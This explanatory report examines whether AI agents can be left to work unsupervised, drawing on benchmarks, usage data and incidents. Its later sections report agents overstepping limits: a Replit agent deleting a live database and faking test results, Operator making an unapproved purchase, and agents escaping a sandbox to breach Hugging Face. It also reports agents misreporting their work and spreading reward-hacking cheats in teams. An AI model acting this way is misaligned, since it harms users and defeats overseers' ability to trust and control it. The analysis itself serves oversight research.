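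Part of the rise comes from better scaffolds rather than better models. In the first study, GPT-5 completed two projects when it operated a computer through its screen and four when it used a command line. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip if needed. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The improvement is still real, because clients can use the same tools.

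The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%. It would still have to halve almost six times to reach 1%. A logistic curve through the first and last scores gives about 16% for mid-2026, close to Fable 5's score. If progress followed that curve, the best agent would reach 80% in about May 2027 and 99% a year later.

Those dates are rough. With only 240 projects, the 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points either way from chance alone, and the scaffolds changed over the period. The curve also assumes that 99% is possible. A second professional wouldn't always do as well as the first, so even a very good freelancer might score well below that.

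### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch's tasks come from a single workplace. In the first round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, research project design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on AI data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

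Epoch checks the work against the requirements it sets for employees, and the score is the percentage the work meets. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to an AI agent. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, reports results for six models, again graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the 17-point difference is further evidence that benchmark scores poorly predict how well an agent does a particular job.

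On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent's approval of its own work is a poor substitute for a person's. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design evaluations.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two examples of such faults from the October round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, though a quick trial run could have exposed the mistake. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

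Epoch also removes tasks that agents have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing mastered tasks makes the remaining set harder than Epoch's work as a whole. If Epoch keeps removing them, agents could take over one task after another while the test still showed that they had mastered none.

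### Why an 82% grade can leave nothing fit to use

Epoch's average measures how many of a task's requirements an agent meets, while the Remote Labor Index counts the projects that a client would accept as a whole. An agent can meet most of the requirements on every task without finishing any task.

Suppose each task has ten requirements and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten 14% of the time (0.82^10), and an agent with a 65% chance on each would do so about 1% of the time. On a set of 11 such tasks, the first agent would complete none of them about one time in five, so Fable 5.2's result isn't surprising. To complete nine tasks in ten, an agent would need a 99% chance of meeting each requirement. The same arithmetic makes long chains of steps difficult, but here it applies to the qualities of a finished product.

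Requirements differ in difficulty and importance. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have gained marks on the easier ones, such as suggesting promising research directions, and lost them on harder ones, such as turning a direction into a workable experiment. Some faults also take more work to fix than others. A designer might fix the crowded chart by deleting half of it, but a researcher would have to rerun the pilot experiment and rewrite the conclusions. A report with one error of the second kind could score 90% and still be worth less than a rough draft that scored 60%.

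A high average is useful to someone who would revise the work anyway. Hong and colleagues accept that the outputs can be helpful, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of them if a person had submitted it. An increase from 65% to 82% can therefore save an editor a lot of time without making the agent safer to leave unsupervised.

Fable 5.2 passed 41% of freelance projects and none of Epoch's tasks, partly because the tests have different standards. A freelance project comes with a complete brief, and graders spend at most 20 minutes comparing the result with one professional's work. Epoch's tasks depend more on judgment, and the people setting the standard know the work well. But Epoch's test is only a handful of tasks from one small research group, and another employer might have accepted some of the work. Most of the freelance projects are private, which keeps developers from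 training on them but also prevents outsiders from examining them. Epoch AI's benchmark review of the *Remote Labor Index* carries the label "Not enough info".

### Why clients can't tell which projects will pass

Single attempts don't show whether Fable 5.2 would complete the same 99 projects again. Even if it would, a client would still have to predict which projects it will fail. The field of work may help with that. In the first study, most successes were in audio, image creation, writing and data work, while agents struggled with work they had to check by looking at it or interacting with it, such as architecture and games. But those agents completed so few projects that the pattern may not hold for Fable 5.2.

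Giving agents only short projects would not reduce failures either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer, so METR-style time horizons fit the data poorly. Agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

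A client's experience also goes out of date. Fable 5.2 completed at least 61 of the projects that Fable 5 had failed, or 30% of them. A client who had learned in the summer what agents couldn't do would have been wrong about many of those projects by November. The scores don't show whether Fable 5.2 failed any projects that Fable 5 had completed. Those failures would be more dangerous, because the client would already have stopped checking that work.

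A client also cannot rely on a quick look. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, and a reviewer had to open it in the right software to see this.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this kind of inspection and adjusted it to match human grades of earlier agents' work. The judge passed far too many of the newer agents' projects, including 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when human graders passed 8.3%, and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when they passed 6.3%. Even if it passed every project the human graders passed, more than half of the work it passed was unacceptable. It ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it could help a client choose an agent but not decide whether to accept a particular project.

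### When a client could stop checking

The index's graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes per project, which gives a rough idea of what checking costs. If a client's time is worth $50 an hour, a check that long costs roughly $10. It is worth doing if the chance of failure multiplied by the extra cost of missing the failure is more than $10.

| Extra cost if nobody catches a failure | Acceptance rate needed to stop checking |
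|---|---|
| $20 | 50% |
| $200 | 95% |
| $2,000 | 99.5% |

At Fable 5.2's acceptance rate, a client would save money by not checking the work only if a missed failure cost less than $17, and few commissioned projects have so little at stake. Clients would also take longer to check than the graders did, because the graders had a professional's version to compare with. If a check took an hour, the limit would rise to $85, and a client who could lose $2,000 would need an acceptance rate of 97.5% before it made sense to stop checking.

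These rates have to hold only for the work that the client leaves unchecked. An agent that fails most projects overall could still work unsupervised in a field where it nearly always succeeds. But showing that it does takes many projects. To be 95% confident that fewer than one result in 20 is unacceptable, a client would need to see 59 acceptable results in a row. The Remote Labor Index averages about ten projects per field, and a perfect record on ten would still be consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

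Automatic screening could lower the acceptance rate an agent needs before clients can stop checking its work. The figures for Opus 4.8 imply that the Center for AI Safety's judge caught at most 89% of unacceptable work. If it caught 89% on Fable 5.2's projects and approved all the good ones, about one in seven approved projects would still be unacceptable. If the agent's acceptance rate before screening rose to 80%, that share would fall to about one in 35. A client could then stop checking work where a missed failure costs up to about $350. These estimates assume that faults don't become harder to detect as agents improve, but the judge's record with newer models suggests that they do.

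## How far users leave agents unsupervised, and what has gone wrong

People who use coding agents can check the work both during and after a task, while a client usually checks a freelance project only on delivery. The companies that run the agents record how often users supervise them during the work. These records are evidence about the agents' reliability only if users are good at judging when they can safely leave an agent unsupervised.

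### What programmers leave to coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Claude. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

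Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to 45 minutes in early January 2026. The programmers Wiblin describes, who left Claude Code working for many hours in December 2025, were therefore a small minority of its users.

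A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each message from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time for users of at least intermediate skill and 15% of the time for novices. The people who delegate most per instruction are therefore also best able to specify the work and notice mistakes, so their habits are a poor guide to what others can safely delegate.

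How long users leave agents unsupervised also depends on what is at stake. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small tasks in software that a business depended on, and one said a typical run lasted between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Another let agents run for 20 to 25 minutes on prototypes. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use had agents working for a combined 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running day and night. That total includes parallel runs, so it doesn't show how long any one agent ran without a person checking it.

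### How businesses limit their agents

Outside programming, companies have kept agents under much tighter control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems already in use or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. 74% relied on people to judge whether the agents' output was correct.

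Only 31 respondents answered the question about how they evaluated their agents, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks and at events about agents. The survey ended before the surge in coding agents that December, and companies may have loosened their limits on agents since then.

The interviews show how businesses could use agents despite naming reliability as their main difficulty. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that investigated faults in running systems could only read data and write a report for an engineer. Other teams tested an agent's changes in an isolated copy of their software before applying them, or offered the agent only to their own staff. Pan and colleagues conclude that these companies got dependable results more from the design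 of the whole system than from better models.

Anthropic found similar restrictions in its sample of about a million actions by agents built on Claude. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, probably because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Claude classified the actions and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true figures for involvement may be lower.

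### Why a longer run is an ambiguous sign

An agent may run for longer because it has improved. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the tasks stayed equally hard, these changes are good evidence that the agent got better.

As users come to trust an agent, they can let it run longer even if the agent itself hasn't changed. The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were also learning to rely on abilities the models already had. The mix of users matters too. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined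 work.

Easier checking also lets users leave agents unsupervised for longer. A programmer can leave an agent alone for an hour if a set of tests will show within a minute whether the result works. How long the agent can run then depends on how good the tests are. A lawyer might have to read every page of a contract drafted by an equally reliable agent.

Users may also have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do read some of what it shows them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

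Anthropic tested this attention with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding project without knowing what the study measured. During the project, they were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. Programmers at work may do better, because the testers had none of their own data at stake and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, a reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven offers little protection, and an employer who counts such approvals as supervision will overestimate how safely the agent works.

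This product, auto mode, uses a second model to review each action and block risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same commands. Since 14 August it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The share of sessions without manual approval no longer measures trust, because the new default would have raised it even if no user had changed their mind about the agent.

If agents are running longer because they have improved, users should make fewer corrections and the same kind of work should contain no more faults. If they are running longer because users have become careless, hidden faults should increase. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. Code that users left almost entirely to the agent introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with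 0.15 for code written jointly and 0.12 for code by people alone. Carelessness would produce this pattern, but people may also leave different kinds of projects to agents, so the figures don't prove that lack of attention caused the difference. Run length alone would not reveal the pattern.

### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then ran commands without permission and deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, and the agent also produced fake data and test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page.

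When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run the unauthorised commands because it panicked. This explanation isn't reliable, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour without access to the cause. The agent also replied, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described the rollback feature.

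Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin even if the agent had been just as unreliable.

An earlier case in 2025 involved much less money. In an account reprinted by the NZ Herald, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought some for $31.43 with a credit card saved on a grocery site, then reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation first. *AI 2027* predicted that people would allow small purchases like this only gradually, as they came to trust agents.

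Both agents broke an explicit limit and then misreported the situation. The false report can do more harm than the original violation. Lemkin seems to have believed at first that he couldn't undo the deletion. If he had kept believing this, he might have spent weeks rebuilding a database he could have restored.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, agents caused a far more serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards for the test but meant to keep them isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped this isolation, compromised parts of the company's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

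OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass without solving their tasks. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

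Impossible tasks contributed a lot. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and some kept trying for days with riskier methods. The agents gained nothing from the attack because they had misunderstood how OpenAI's scoring worked.

Much of this was competent long-horizon work. The agents divided up the labour, built tools for one another and achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have managed alone. A time horizon measures this kind of persistence as a strength, but for anyone who has to leave an agent unsupervised, it is an advantage only if the agent stays within its assignment.

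The incident also casts doubt on the usual remedy, restricting agents' access. Removing the Replit agent's access to the database it destroyed would have prevented the damage, but at Hugging Face, agents obtained access that nobody had given them. The businesses that Pan and colleagues studied depend heavily on restricting access, which protects them less as agents get better at security work. Human supervision was also slow to help. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, more than a week after the attack began.

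These were unusual conditions. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, relaxed their safeguards and let some of them work for an exceptionally long time. The case is strong evidence of how much damage capable agents can do, but it doesn't show how often an agent doing a company's accounts would go beyond its instructions.

### Why more agents don't always make a better check

Employers might hope to replace human review with several agents that check one another. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks and three reviewing agents each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss one failure in a thousand, so 0.02% of tasks end in an unnoticed failure.

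If each reviewer still misses 10% of failures, but half of those are failures that none of them can detect, about 1% of tasks end in an unnoticed failure, fifty times as many as before. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because they have the same blind spot.

In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it let through (5%). People were worse at catching the commands that the automatic check missed, so combining the two would be less effective than their separate scores suggest.

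Agents can also copy cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, four fifths of which used the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

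Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it. The reviewer used the same model as the workers, so the model could recognise a cheat as unacceptable and still write one. A careful reviewer can keep such work from reaching a customer, but if it wrongly accepts a cheat even once, most of a team may copy it.

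Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Something similar happened on a larger scale at Hugging Face, where more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

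Agents don't always copy a cheat they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When a new agent took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen one, it cheated on the next problem 39% of the time, not much more than the 32% after an empty record. An employer could therefore reduce shared failures by using different models as reviewers, hiding earlier attempts from them and testing the work in ways the agents can't see. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may be very different in ordinary work. But the experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team.

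### Rates, reversals and liability

Reported incidents can rise while agents become safer. OpenAI's Codex had more than five million weekly users by June 2026, over six times as many as in February, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). If reported incidents had tripled over the same period, the number per user would have halved. The number per task would have fallen further if each user was also giving the agent more work.

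Counts also treat very different events alike. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Operator's egg purchase and one for the Replit deletion. The break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later found four other services its agents had breached. Descriptions can also be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the data loss permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data.

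Many failures never become public. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious. Better logging would at first raise the number of recorded incidents, even if agents behaved as before.

A more useful record would give severe failures per task, grouped by the agent's permissions. Anthropic has published something close to this for Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These aren't failure rates, because they leave out the sessions that weren't flagged. If Anthropic flags one in a thousand manually approved sessions, at least 6 in every 100,000 contain such harm. If it flags one in fifty,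 at least 126 do, and an employer would make very different decisions at that rate.

Records of agent work that people later undo would capture failures too small for an incident database. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 coding sessions, in which only 44% of the code written by agents survived into the final version. Programmers also throw away good drafts, so the other 56% wasn't all faulty. A better measure would be how often people undo an agent's finished work within, say, a month. A fall in that rate for the same kind of task, while people checked less of the work, would suggest that agents had become more dependable, provided people still discovered the failures.

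Companies could also show confidence in agents by accepting liability for the agents' actions. An insurer that charges $5 per task to cover a loss of $50,000 would lose money if such losses happened more than once in 10,000 tasks. Unlike a customer clicking through permission requests, the insurer therefore has a reason to estimate the failure rate carefully. But a policy that requires human approval, excludes deleted data or caps compensation at the price of a subscription is weak evidence that agents can work reliably unattended.

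Fortune reported in August 2026 that it was unclear whether the law would treat OpenAI's agents as separate entities or as an extension of the company. If courts hold suppliers responsible regardless of their contracts, accepting liability will no longer be a voluntary sign of confidence, although insurance prices will still be informative. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode. If Anthropic dropped that advice and agreed to pay for the resulting damage, that would be much stronger evidence of reliability than another rise in automatic approvals.
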